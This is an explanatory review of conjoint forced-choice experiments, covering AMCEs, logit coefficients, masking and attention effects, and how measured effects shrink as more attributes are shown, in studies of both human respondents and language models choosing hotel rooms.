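# Do multi-attribute forced-choice tests distort the preferences inferred from AI models?

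## What does a conjoint experiment measure, and what changes when the respondent is an AI model?

A conjoint experiment measures how much each feature of an option affects a choice between options that differ in several features at once. Marketing researchers have used the method since the early 1970s to study buyers, and since 2014 it has spread quickly in political science, mostly in studies of voters. Researchers now put the same kind of question to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, and infer the models' preferences from the answers. In people, the results can depend on how many features the test shows and how sharply they differ, so a model's results may also partly reflect the design of the test.

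Suppose a respondent must choose between two rooms in the same hotel. Room A has a city view and no access to the hotel club, and costs HK$2,000 a night. Room B has a harbour view and club access, and costs HK$2,800. Each room is a *profile*. View, club access and price are *attributes*, and "harbour" and "city" are the two *levels* of the view attribute. The task is a *forced choice* because the respondent must name one room and cannot answer "equal" or "neither". The researcher draws the levels at random, records the answer, and repeats the question with new rooms. These attributes come from a survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel, which Reusens, Goethals and colleagues turned into a test for language models in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026).

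Each room's view is assigned at random, so harbour rooms and city rooms have, on average, the same prices, the same club access and the same competing rooms. If respondents pick harbour rooms more often, they do so because of the view.

### The average marginal component effect

The usual summary of such data is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced. It is the average change in the probability that respondents pick a profile when one attribute moves from one level to another, averaged over the profile's other attributes and over the rival profile. In their notation, slightly shortened:

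$$\bar{\pi}_l(t_1,t_0,p(\mathbf{t})) = E\left[\,Y_i(t_1,\,T_{ijk[-l]},\,\mathbf{T}_{i[-j]k}) - Y_i(t_0,\,T_{ijk[-l]},\,\mathbf{T}_{i[-j]k})\,\right]$$

Here *i* is the respondent, *k* the task, *j* the profile and *l* the attribute under study. The levels *t*₁ and *t*₀ could be harbour and city. *Y* equals 1 if the respondent would pick the room and 0 if not. The two *T* terms stand for the room's remaining attributes and all the attributes of the other room. The expectation *E* averages over respondents and over *p*(**t**), the distribution of profiles.

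For example, a hypothetical respondent always chooses the cheaper room. If the prices are equal, they choose the room with a harbour view, and if the views are also the same, they choose the one with club access.

| Task | Room A | Room B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harbour, no club, 2,000 | city, club, 2,000 | A |
| 2 | harbour, no club, 2,000 | harbour, club, 2,000 | B |
| 3 | harbour, club, 2,800 | city, no club, 2,800 | A |
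| 4 | city, no club, 2,800 | city, club, 2,800 | B |
| 5 | harbour, club, 2,800 | harbour, no club, 2,000 | B |
| 6 | city, no club, 2,000 | harbour, club, 2,800 | A |
| 7 | harbour, club, 2,000 | city, no club, 2,800 | A |
| 8 | city, club, 2,800 | city, no club, 2,000 | B |

The respondent picked five of the eight rooms with a harbour view and three of the eight city rooms, so the estimated AMCE of a harbour view is 5/8 − 3/8, or 25 percentage points. The same subtraction gives 2/8 − 6/8, or −50 points, for the higher price and 4/8 − 4/8, or zero, for club access. This respondent does use club access to break ties, but eight tasks are too few to detect so small an effect. Over all possible pairs of rooms, with every level equally likely and a coin toss between identical rooms, the true AMCEs are 25 points for a harbour view, −50 for the higher price and 12.5 for club access.

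Real studies are larger, but they still cover only a small fraction of the possible profiles. In one example, Hainmueller and colleagues showed 311 Americans pairs of presidential candidates described by eight attributes. The attributes allow 186,624 different candidates, of which the respondents saw 3,466. That is too few to estimate the effect of one complete candidate against another, but enough to estimate an average over candidates.

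Because an AMCE is an average, its value depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose the researcher sets the price at HK$2,000 nine times out of ten. Two rooms then cost the same in 82 per cent of tasks instead of 50, so the choice depends on the view more often, and the view's AMCE rises from 25 to 41 points even though the respondent's rule has not changed. Hainmueller and colleagues include *p*(**t**) in the definition to make this dependence explicit, and they suggest weighting every combination of levels equally by default. But the statistician Kosuke Imai, in his conference slides *Conjoint Controversy* (2020), warned against uniform distributions unless the researcher can justify them. The AMCE also depends on which attributes are included. Fu and Li (2025) argue in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* that adding attributes can shrink an effect or even reverse its sign.

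The simple subtraction recovers the AMCE only under three assumptions. The first is no carry-over, meaning that a respondent who sees the same two profiles gives the same answer whatever came in earlier tasks. This fails if, for instance, the respondent judges every later price against a very cheap room in task 1. The second is that profile order has no effect, so swapping Room A and Room B never changes which room wins. Researchers can check both by comparing first tasks with later ones and left-hand profiles with right-hand ones. The third is random assignment, which the researcher controls. If the researcher forbids some combinations, as Hainmueller and colleagues did for immigrant doctors without a college education, the researcher has to compare the levels within groups of profiles that could have had either one.

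The method assumes nothing about how people decide, so they may weigh every attribute or follow a strict order of priority like the hotel guest above. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) restates this for regression, noting that when attributes are randomised independently, an ordinary least-squares coefficient equals the AMCE even if preferences are not additive.

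### Other summaries of the same choices

The *marginal mean* of a level is the share of profiles with that level that respondents picked. In the table it is 62.5 per cent for a harbour view and 37.5 per cent for a city view, and the AMCE is the difference between them. With marginal means, the researcher doesn't have to choose a baseline level, which helps when an attribute has many levels and no natural zero.

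Economists more often fit a *logit model*. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, a test of 28 language models on hotel bookings, uses a form that in outline reads

$$\Pr(A) = \sigma\big(c + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

where *x* lists the attributes, β holds one coefficient for each, *c* absorbs any constant pull towards the first option, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns a score into a probability. The coefficients come on a scale that depends on choice noise, the part of the choices that the attributes do not explain. A respondent who chooses more consistently gets larger coefficients on everything, which is an obstacle to comparing models.

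Dividing one coefficient by another removes the scale. If the harbour view has a coefficient of 0.8 and each extra Hong Kong dollar has −0.002, the *willingness to pay* for the view is 0.8 / 0.002 = HK$400. Halving both coefficients doesn't change it. Among the 20 models for which Kireyev could estimate the ratio well, willingness to pay for one extra point of guest rating ranged from $68 to $1,071 a night and was unrelated to how decisively a model chose.

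An attribute's AMCE can differ greatly from its *weight*, meaning how much it counts in the respondent's evaluation. The hotel guest in the table might give 4 points to the lower price, 2 to the harbour view and 1 to the club, or might give them 100, 2 and 1. Both sets of weights produce the same choice in every possible pair, and so the same AMCEs. But the view is worth HK$400 to the guest under the first set and HK$16 under the second. We can't infer from the choices which set is the guest's, because the test offered only two prices, HK$800 apart.

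This affects how some researchers convert AMCEs into dollars. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve language models recommend one hotel out of five, and they convert each AMCE by dividing it by the AMCE of a dollar. For the invented guest, this gives HK$400 whichever set of weights is true. The calculation compares two shifts in choice share, so the result need not be the price at which the chooser would be indifferent. Fitting a logit model would not solve the problem, because the attributes predict every choice perfectly and the estimated coefficients then grow without limit. Baig and colleagues expected something close to this from language models with the randomness switched off, and planned to report a corrected estimate or plain choice shares instead.

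### An average over people who disagree

When there are many respondents, an AMCE can also indicate the opposite of what most of them prefer, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* In their example, which Imai reproduces, three of the five voters rank the Republican man first, followed by the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Democratic woman. The other two rank the Democratic woman first, followed by the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Republican man.

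When both candidates belong to the same party, the man beats the woman three votes to two, whether they are Republicans or Democrats. Across all pairings, however, the two male candidates receive 14 of the 30 votes and the two women receive 16, so the AMCE of being male is −2/30, or −1/15. The three voters who favour men care mostly about party and use gender only to choose between candidates of the same party. The two who favour women put gender first, so it decides more of their choices. The AMCE combines how many people prefer a level with how strongly they prefer it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

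Kirk Bansak and the inventors of the AMCE replied to this criticism in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023). They accept the arithmetic but defend combining the direction and strength of preferences in one measure. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so votes depend on how strongly voters care about each difference. Most voters might favour a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but if almost none would change their vote over it, an AMCE near zero is the useful answer. Bansak and colleagues interpret the AMCE as an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share in an election that resembles the experiment.

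Imai concluded that the two sides agree on what an AMCE is and disagree only about which quantity a researcher should want. That seems right, but the warning still applies to anyone who reads a positive AMCE as "most respondents prefer this". Estimating effects separately for each respondent, as Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten tried to do in *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, would solve part of the problem. People tire long before they have answered enough questions to make these estimates precise, but a language model can answer thousands.

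### A language model as the respondent

With a model in the respondent's place, the subtraction is the same, but the average runs over something else. There is one system, and what varies is the prompt, the text that the researcher sends to it. For a model *m* the AMCE becomes

$$E_{w,T}\big[\Pr\nolimits_m(\text{pick}\mid t_1,T,w) - \Pr\nolimits_m(\text{pick}\mid t_0,T,w)\big]$$

where *T* is the rest of both profiles and *w* the wording around them. Reusens and colleagues generated the 480 rooms that seven hotel attributes allow and paired them into 240 choices. Their prompt tells the model that a user relies on it for all decisions, and that it must answer A or B and add nothing else. They fitted a separate logit model to each system. They saw no reason for the more elaborate versions that allow tastes to vary across people, because every answer comes from the same source. Baig and colleagues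 varied the wording too, with nine phrasings of the request and three kinds of traveller, and collected 3,024 choices per model in their main experiment. An estimate from either study belongs to its prompts as much as to its attributes.

The answers may also be nearly deterministic. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a model's output, and at zero the model returns its most probable answer nearly every time. The probabilities in the formula are then close to 0 or 1. An AMCE of 25 points then means that changing the level turns rejection into selection in a quarter of the cases, after subtracting any cases where it does the reverse, rather than exerting a modest pull in each choice. Asking the same question again adds almost no information, so the margin of error reflects which profiles and wordings the researcher drew. Kireyev used temperature zero, as did Reusens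 and colleagues. Baig and colleagues used 0.7 in their main experiment, reasoning that consumer assistants run with some randomness and that standard choice models assume a random component in each decision.

Carry-over between tasks is easier to rule out with a model than with people. If the researcher sends each task as a separate call, with no earlier tasks in the text, earlier tasks can't affect later answers and fatigue can't build up. Carry-over can return if the researcher includes earlier choices in the prompt. When Reusens and colleagues added past bookings of expensive rooms, the estimated willingness to pay rose, and when they added cheap bookings, it fell.

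Order effects are a much bigger problem. Five of the 28 models that Kireyev tested picked whichever hotel came first in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. Kireyev ran each task in both orders, which keeps a position effect from biasing the other estimates but can't recover preferences from a model that always answers "A". Such a model picks every hotel exactly half the time once the orders are balanced, so all its AMCEs are zero. Those AMCEs alone can't distinguish it from a model that processed the descriptions but had no preference about anything in them. Reusens and colleagues found the same pattern in the smaller models they tried, along with some that seemed to prefer higher prices, and excluded those models from their results.

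The objection of Abramson and colleagues is much weaker for a single model under a single prompt, since there are no other respondents to outweigh. It applies again when researchers pool results. Across their twelve models, Baig and colleagues found that being listed first was worth about $12 a night. One model's first-place advantage was roughly ten times the pooled one, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any particular model.

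### A model's own choices and imitated people

Researchers give conjoint tasks to language models for two purposes. The first is to learn what the model itself will choose, as in the hotel studies above, since people may soon let models make their bookings. The second is to replace or supplement human respondents. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) proposes running a conjoint study on perhaps a tenth of the usual participants and having a model simulate the rest. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes "digital twins" of individual customers for the same kind of work, and cautions that designs made for people need adjusting before they are given to a model.

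Matching human choices is a measure of success only when the model is meant to imitate people. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, gave five models the demographic details of participants in six published conjoint studies and showed them the same profiles. The models sometimes recovered the direction of an effect but did poorly on its size, on differences between groups of people, and on individuals' choices. These results probably overstate the models' ability, because the published findings may well have been in their training data.

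There is no human answer that a model's own choices should match. Baig and colleagues found that an eco-certificate raised a hotel's chance of recommendation by 11.6 points, making it the third most important signal after rating and price, higher than research on human travellers would suggest. That difference would be an error in a simulation of travellers, but in an audit of a booking assistant it is a finding that a hotel owner might act on. Reusens and colleagues likewise use human willingness to pay to interpret their results, but don't treat it as a target for the models.

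When a prompt asks a model to book for a particular user, such as "a student on a tight budget", the model still makes the choice itself, but its answer also depends on what it associates with that kind of user. To see how much the description affects the answer, Baig and colleagues repeated some of their tasks with neutral text in its place.

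## Why can an attribute's measured effect shrink when more attributes are shown?

Adding attributes can shrink an attribute's AMCE by changing the respondent's preferences, but the AMCE can also shrink when those preferences stay the same. It measures how often the attribute decides a choice, and any added attribute may decide that choice instead.

### A chooser whose weights never change

Suppose a guest gives a hotel room one point each for a harbour view, club access, breakfast and late check-out. The guest picks the room with more points, tosses a coin if they tie, and ignores any feature the test doesn't show. Every room has each feature with probability one half.

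If the test shows only the view, the guest always picks a harbour room over a city room and picks at random between two rooms with the same view. The guest picks a harbour room 75 per cent of the time and a city room 25 per cent of the time. The AMCE of the view is the difference, 50 points.

When the rooms have more attributes, the view affects the choice only if their scores are close. Suppose we replace a room's city view with a harbour view, which adds one point. If the room was level with its rival, its chance of winning rises from ½ to 1. If it was one point behind, its chance rises from 0 to ½. Otherwise, its chance stays the same. The AMCE is therefore half the probability that the room with the city view is level or one point behind.

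With two attributes, the city-view room either has club access or doesn't, and its rival can have any of four combinations, which makes eight equally likely cases. The room ties with its rival in three cases and trails by one point in three others, so the AMCE is ½ × 6/8 = 0.375.

With three attributes there are 32 cases. The city-view room has 0, 1 or 2 points in 1, 2 and 1 of its four versions. The rival has 0, 1, 2 or 3 points in 1, 3, 3 and 1 of its eight. The room is level in 1×1 + 2×3 + 1×3 = 10 cases and one point behind in 1×3 + 2×3 + 1×1 = 10, so the AMCE is ½ × 20/32 = 0.3125. The same count for *n* attributes gives

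$$\text{AMCE}(n) = \frac{1}{4^n}\binom{2n}{n} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}}$$

| Attributes shown | AMCE of the view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.3125 |
| 4 | 0.273 |
| 10 | 0.176 |
| 22 | 0.120 |

However many attributes are shown, the guest would give up a harbour view for club access plus even the slightest extra benefit. The trade-off ratio between the view and club access stays at 1, but the AMCE with 22 attributes is less than half the AMCE with four.

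An added attribute shrinks another attribute's AMCE only if it can sometimes outweigh or offset that attribute. For example, the guest in the previous section put price first, then the view, then the club. If the researcher adds breakfast and this guest uses it only to break the remaining ties, the other three AMCEs stay at −50, 25 and 12.5 points.

For the same reason, the ratio between two AMCEs can change. Suppose a guest gives 2 points for the view and 1 for the club. With only these two attributes, the room with the view always wins when the rooms differ on it, so the view's AMCE is 0.50. The club affects the choice only when the rooms don't differ on the view, so its AMCE is 0.25. The ratio is 2.00, which happens to match the ratio of the weights. If the researcher adds breakfast, worth 1 point, club and breakfast together can tie with the view. The view's AMCE then falls to 15/32,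 or about 0.469, and the club's falls to 7/32, or about 0.219. The ratio becomes 15/7, or about 2.14.

That drift is small, but it can be much larger when one attribute dominates. If the price-first guest gives 100 points to the lower price, 2 to the view and 1 to the club, the AMCE of price is twice the size of the AMCE of the view. Adding a fourth attribute worth 2 points leaves the AMCE of price at 0.50 but lowers that of the view to 0.1875, so the ratio rises to 2.67, even though the guest still gives price 50 times as many points as the view. A researcher who ranks attributes by AMCE, or divides one AMCE by another, could therefore report a change in priorities that never happened.

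### Fu and Li's attention argument

Fu and Li argue that effects shrink because the weights themselves change. In their account, people can attend to only a few things at once, and a test concentrates attention on whatever it displays. As evidence from outside surveys, they cite a field experiment in which demand fell by 8 per cent when shops displayed prices with the tax included. The attributes a respondent takes into account are the *consideration set*. An *attention effect* is a change in an estimate caused by the test changing this set.

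In their model the respondent values a profile at

$$V = \sum_k \alpha_k\,u_k(X_k), \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

where *u* says how good a level is and α is the attribute's weight. They make two assumptions about the test. It shows only some of the attributes that the respondent would consider outside it, and leaving the others out doesn't change the ratios between the weights that remain. Those weights must again sum to one, so they all grow by the same factor. If the test shows the first *k* attributes, the factor is

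$$\delta = \frac{1}{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_k}$$

Improving one attribute then raises *V* δ times as much in the test as outside it. Fu and Li call this amplification bias, and it is larger when the test omits attributes that matter a lot.

Suppose a guest's weights when booking a real room are 0.30 for price, 0.25 for guest rating, 0.20 for the view, 0.15 for location and 0.10 for the club. A test that shows only price, view and club covers 0.60 of the total weight, so δ is 1/0.60, or 1.67. This raises the view's weight from 0.20 to 0.33 and price's from 0.30 to 0.50. Adding guest rating to the test increases the total covered to 0.85 and lowers the view's weight to 0.24. The view's effect on *V* shrinks, but the view is still worth two thirds as much as the price difference.

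Fu and Li infer from this that AMCEs should fall as attributes are added, and they tested that prediction on the effect of a candidate's gender. In a retitled version of the work, *A Formal Theory of Survey Experiment Generalizability* (first posted in 2024, revised in 2026), they attribute the larger effects in surveys to "consideration-set compression". They write in the abstract that survey effects "can be larger" than real ones, a weaker claim than their earlier one that survey effects generally are larger.

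### Why a falling AMCE doesn't prove the argument

The proposition concerns *V*, which the researcher never observes. Fu and Li say that they lose no generality by working with *V* instead of the choice, because the difference in *V* determines which profile the respondent picks. But in a forced choice without noise, only the sign of that difference matters. The respondent picks Room A if

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\,[u_k(A) - u_k(B)] > 0$$

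and multiplying every weight by 1.67 can't turn a positive sum into a negative one. With weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, the guest picks the same room from every pair as with 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. All the AMCEs are therefore the same too.

If each attribute has two equally likely levels one unit of *u* apart, the view's AMCE is 23.6 points in the full booking, where all five attributes vary, and 28.1 in the short test, where only price, view and club do. It grows by a factor of 1.19, not 1.67, and would grow just as much if the guest's weights had never been rescaled. So Fu and Li may well be right that a short test gives larger AMCEs than a real decision with more considerations. But larger AMCEs in a short test aren't evidence for the attention effect, because a chooser with fixed weights would also produce them.

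The assumption that the weights sum to one is a claim about behaviour only if respondents have limited attention, so that considering one attribute leaves less for the rest. If it is only a choice of units, then the values of *V* from a short test and a long one are in different units and can't be compared directly.

That hypothesis is reasonable for people, but other models don't assume it. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) describes a phone buyer who notices screen size with one probability and camera quality with another, and these probabilities need not sum to one. Under one of the paper's two choice rules, adding attributes never makes a phone more likely to be chosen and can make it less likely. The lost probability goes to a default such as buying nothing, which a forced choice rules out.

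Diluted weights affect forced choices when the answers contain noise. Suppose a guest picks Room A with probability σ(*m*), where *m* is Room A's points minus the other room's and σ is the logistic function. At first, the guest gives 2 points to each of two attributes. The researcher then shows four attributes, and the guest either still gives 2 points to each or divides the original 4 points among all four.

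| Attributes shown | Points for each | AMCE without noise | AMCE with noise | Logit coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 37.5 | 31.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 27.3 | 18.4 | 1 |

With noise, the arithmetic lowers the AMCE from 31.1 to 24.3 points, and diluting the weights lowers it further to 18.4. Without noise, dilution doesn't change the AMCE. The logit coefficient in the last column distinguishes the two causes, because it stays at 2 when the weights are fixed and drops to 1 when they are diluted.

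But it would also drop to 1 if the guest still gave 2 points to each attribute and the noise doubled. A longer description could well make a tired reader's choices that much noisier. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that choices reveal only the product of a weight and a scale parameter, which shrinks as noise grows. Halving every weight therefore gives the same choice probabilities as halving the scale, for every pair of profiles. Asking each question many times doesn't distinguish the two, because both make the answers less consistent to the same degree.

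An attribute's effect on ratings may also shrink while a guest's weights stay fixed, because ratings usually have to fit a fixed scale. Rooms with ten attributes differ more in total points than rooms with two, so the guest may make each point count for less on the scale. If the guest instead added the same amount to the rating for each point, a harbour view would have the same effect however many attributes the test showed, and a shrinking effect would suggest dilution.

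### When one attribute stands in for another

Unlike the guests above, real respondents often guess at attributes the test leaves out. *Masking* occurs when they infer these attributes from one that is shown, so the shown attribute's estimated effect includes the effect of those inferences. Hainmueller and colleagues raised this possibility about earlier immigration research, where an apparent effect of an immigrant's country of origin might have reflected assumptions about education or legal entry.

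In a hypothetical example, a voter gives a candidate 3 points for being a Democrat and has no preference between men and women. The voter also believes that 60 per cent of female candidates and 40 per cent of male candidates are Democrats. If the test shows gender but not party, the voter expects 1.8 points from a woman and 1.2 from a man, and so appears to prefer women by 0.6 points.

Without noise, the voter picks the woman in every mixed pair, and gender has an AMCE of 50 points when it is the only attribute shown. With the logistic noise used above, the AMCE is 14.6 points. In both cases, it falls to zero once the researcher shows the party. When choices are less noisy, a slight inference about party can therefore produce a larger AMCE for gender in a test with few attributes.

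Masking can even reverse the sign of an effect. If the voter rates a female candidate 0.2 points lower than an otherwise identical man, the total effect of being a woman is +0.4 when the party is missing and −0.2 when it is shown, even though the voter's weights and beliefs stay the same.

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, define masking as the difference between an attribute's AMCE in a test without the other attributes and its AMCE in a test that includes them. For one omitted attribute, their result is

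$$\text{masking} = E[\gamma_i A_i]$$

where γ is the effect of the omitted attribute on respondent *i*'s answer and *A* is how much the displayed attribute changes the respondent's guess about it. There is no masking if the respondent doesn't care about the omitted attribute or doesn't infer anything about it. In the voter's case γ is 3 points and *A* is 0.2, which gives the 0.6 above, although Bansak and colleagues apply the formula to the answers themselves rather than to points.

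They stress that both AMCEs are valid causal estimates, but of different quantities. The test without party measures how people react to a candidate's gender when they know little else, rather than their preference about gender as such. That reaction may be what a researcher studying voters who skim a ballot paper wants to measure.

To find attributes that wouldn't cause masking, Bansak and colleagues asked 2,489 people to guess missing facts about a candidate from the candidate's party, age, and positions on same-sex marriage and health care. They kept an attribute only if none of these four details shifted guesses about it by more than seven percentage points. Five of the sixteen attributes passed: marital status, a famous relative, and the candidate's elementary school, favourite highway, and holiday spot.

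An average of zero in such a test doesn't rule out masking. Suppose Democratic voters assume that female candidates are Democrats, and Republican voters assume that female candidates are Republicans. The guesses cancel out on average, but both groups become more likely to pick the woman. Bansak and colleagues call this complex masking. They looked for signs of it across party, income, gender and age groups, and concluded that it was unlikely in their data.

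They then reason that if added attributes cause no masking, any fall in the original AMCEs must come from respondents paying less attention. This works for an attribute with no weight, such as a favourite highway, because it never affects the comparison. It doesn't work for attributes that respondents care about, such as the pillows and other features that Bansak and colleagues added to a test about hotel rooms. Their derivation assumes that attributes add up in the answer without interactions, but in a forced choice the effect of one attribute depends on how close the rooms are on the others. For the equal-weights guest, going from four attributes to 22 lowers the AMCE from 27 points to 12 with no loss of attention.

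### Three patterns to look for

A researcher can repeat a test with more attributes, fit a logit model to each version, and compare the coefficients with the AMCEs. If the AMCEs fall while the coefficients hold steady, the arithmetic of forced choice can explain the fall without any change in the respondent's weights or noise.

The comparison works only if the statistical model includes every attribute the test shows. O'Reilly's *Unobserved Heterogeneity*, a section of a textbook on logistic regression, treats any relevant attribute missing from the model as noise, which shrinks the coefficients. For a related reason, teaching slides from the University of Notre Dame warn against comparing coefficients between logit models with different sets of variables. In the example with four attributes worth 2 points each, a model that includes only the view would estimate its coefficient at 1.06 instead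 of 2. A researcher who added attributes to the test but left them out of the analysis would mistake this drop for a change in the respondent.

If all the coefficients shrink in the same proportion, either the weights have become diluted or the noise has grown. Fu and Li's model predicts this pattern because δ is the same for every attribute. Inattention produces a similar pattern. Bansak and colleagues show that if respondents ignore the attributes in a fraction *p* of tasks, every AMCE is multiplied by 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.2, a 30-point effect becomes 24 points and a 10-point effect becomes 8. The logit coefficients also shrink, but only roughly in proportion. Researchers can't tell from the choices which explanation is right, but they don't have to know if they only need trade-off ratios, because the common factor cancels.

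If the ratios between coefficients, or their signs, change by more than sampling error can explain, either the respondent now makes different trade-offs or the added attributes have removed some masking. Trade-offs could change, for example, if weights depend on how sharply the levels contrast, as they do in Fu and Li's separate model of salience. The ratios must be calculated from the logit coefficients, because AMCE ratios can change even when trade-offs and masking do not.

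A researcher can separate masking from altered trade-offs by showing the added attribute at the same level in both profiles. If both candidates are Democrats, the voter doesn't need to guess their parties from their genders, and party adds the same 3 points to each. If the effect of gender disappears at this step, it was probably due to masking. If the ratios change only when the parties also differ, the voter is more likely to be weighing the attributes differently.

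## What happened when researchers varied the number of attributes shown to people?

Measured effects usually shrink when people are shown more attributes, and they shrink more when the new attributes matter to the choice. When researchers added 35 trivial facts about political candidates, the main effects fell by about 14 per cent in one sample and 24 per cent in another. Adding 18 real features to descriptions of hotel rooms reduced the main effects by more than half. There is much less evidence that adding attributes changes the trade-offs people make.

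### Trivial facts about candidates

Bansak and colleagues ran both experiments to find out when respondents begin to *satisfice*, which in survey research means taking shortcuts instead of reading everything. To rule out masking, they chose filler attributes that people couldn't guess from the core attributes under study. They then showed new respondents the core attributes plus a randomly assigned number of fillers.

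For the candidate experiment, the researchers started with the five fillers described earlier, such as a favourite highway. They had planned to reject any attribute for which guesses shifted by more than five percentage points, but raised the limit to seven after seeing the guesses and before running the main experiment. This let them keep marital status, for which one shift reached 5.5 points.

Each respondent chose between two US Senate candidates 15 times. The core attributes were party, age, and positions on same-sex marriage and health care. Adding five filler attributes made so little difference that the researchers went up to 35, including the name of the family dog, the candidate's favourite childhood dinosaur and the direction the front door faces. They didn't test these extra fillers for masking, though few voters are likely to link a dog's name to a party. The respondents were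 4,097 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 2,786 through Survey Sampling International (SSI).

The table gives AMCEs in percentage points for respondents who lean towards one of the two main parties. Each figure is the advantage of a candidate whose party or position matches the respondent's party. The standard errors range from 1.2 to 3.0 points.

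| Sample | Candidate matches on | No fillers | 6 fillers | 35 fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | party | 19.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 |
| Mechanical Turk | same-sex marriage | 22.8 | 23.3 | 20.6 |
| Mechanical Turk | health care | 19.3 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| SSI | party | 19.7 | 17.2 | 17.6 |
| SSI | same-sex marriage | 19.0 | 15.8 | 12.2 |
| SSI | health care | 14.6 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

The penalty for being 72 rather than 42 roughly halved in both samples, from 8.0 to 4.1 points on Mechanical Turk and from 7.4 to 4.0 at SSI. Together, the core attributes explained 13.1 per cent of the variation in choices on Mechanical Turk without fillers and 9.8 per cent with 35. At SSI, the share fell from 10.3 to 5.9 per cent. This share depends on the squares of the AMCEs, so the drops correspond to AMCEs about 14 and 24 per cent smaller overall.

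The arithmetic of forced choice can't explain these drops, because the fillers had little or no weight. Inattention can explain them if respondents ignored the profiles in an extra 14 per cent of tasks on Mechanical Turk and 24 per cent at SSI. All the AMCEs should then shrink in the same proportion. At SSI the party effect fell to 89 per cent of its original size and the same-sex marriage effect to 64 per cent, but the difference is within sampling error. The result therefore fits the second of the three patterns in the previous section, in which all the effects shrink in proportion and the trade-offs don't change.

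The SSI figures are more reliable than the Mechanical Turk ones. On Mechanical Turk, everyone who saw no fillers answered before the presidential election of 8 November 2016, while everyone who saw 25 or 35 answered on 21 November. The election may have changed how much party and policy mattered to voters. The effects fell further at SSI, where the team assigned respondents to all the lengths during the same nine days.

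### Features that matter to hotel guests

Because researchers seldom add attributes they expect to be irrelevant, Bansak and colleagues' second experiment used fillers that guests might care about but couldn't infer from the core attributes. They tested 38 possibilities on 3,291 people and kept 18, including pillow material, how often staff replace the towels, and whether the hotel offers free breakfast or free laundry. In March 2017, another 3,307 people on Mechanical Turk chose between rooms with four core attributes and 0 to 18 fillers, for up to 22 in total.

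| Core attribute | No fillers | 6 fillers | 18 fillers | Share kept with 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean rather than mountain view | 17.5 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 47% |
| King bed and small couch | 9.8 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 38% |
| Paid fast wireless, not free standard | −30.3 | −19.4 | −13.1 | 43% |

The fourth core attribute, the floor, hardly mattered at any length.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that their main quantities are "generally stable". They say six fillers is the realistic comparison, because political scientists rarely use more than ten attributes, and that the effects then keep at least two thirds of their size. By their own estimates, the effects of the view and the bed kept just over 80 per cent of their size, but the effect of the wireless charge kept only 64 per cent. "Stable" fairly describes the candidate experiment and the order of the hotel attributes, but somewhat overstates how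 well the hotel effects kept their size.

Arithmetic could account for the whole hotel decline only if each filler attribute were worth about 27 points in a four-attribute test, more than an ocean view and nearly as much as the wireless charge. For the equal-weights guest in the previous section, going from four attributes to 22 leaves 44 per cent of the original AMCE, almost exactly the share that remained for the hotel respondents, but that guest cares about each new attribute as much as each of the original four.

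Free breakfast might come close for some people, but the fillers also included the position of the ceiling fan and whether the hallway has paintings or photographs. If each filler were worth ten points instead, a rough calculation suggests that the core effects would have kept about 80 per cent of their size. Guests' opposite tastes complicate this estimate, because a foam pillow may attract some guests and put off others, changing many choices while its average effect stays near zero. Even so, arithmetic probably explains only part of the fall in the core effects, and less attention, noisier answers or diluted weights explain the rest.

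Respondents also rated every room, and the effects on ratings shrank much as the effects on choices did, even though a rating doesn't depend on which room narrowly wins. This evidence is weaker than it would be if separate groups had made the choices and the ratings, since respondents may have rated the rooms to fit their choices. The fixed rating scale may also have contributed to the shrinkage.

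The logit comparison from the previous section would help separate the arithmetic from the other causes, but Bansak and colleagues used linear regressions on the core attributes alone. Their data are public, so another researcher could fit the logit models. If the coefficients fell, noise would be a serious possibility, because other researchers who repeated eight prominent conjoint studies found high measurement error in every one.

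Bansak and colleagues care more about the relative sizes of effects than their absolute sizes. They report that the core effects fell at almost the same rate, which would leave comparisons between attributes intact. The wireless charge had 1.7 times the effect of the view without fillers and 1.6 times with 18 fillers. But the standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 40 per cent in this ratio to a rise of about 45 per cent. And since these are ratios of AMCEs, even a constant ratio wouldn't prove that guests would pay the same price for the view.

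### The argument over the minor attributes

Fu and Li reanalysed the hotel data and reached a less reassuring conclusion. They estimated the effects of both the fillers and the core attributes separately for each of the 11 groups, then checked which effects changed sign or rank as the descriptions grew longer. The signs switched between groups for the room service menu, the minibar, the closet and the pillows, but not for the view, the towels or the wireless charge. The wireless charge remained the most important attribute in every group.

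They interpret the switching as support for their theory, in which adding attributes can change how much each one stands out and so reverse an effect. They concede that the data have little statistical power and few of the estimates are significant, but they expect that some reversals might become significant with more respondents. They add that an effect that fades to zero would also fit the theory, which makes the prediction hard to disprove.

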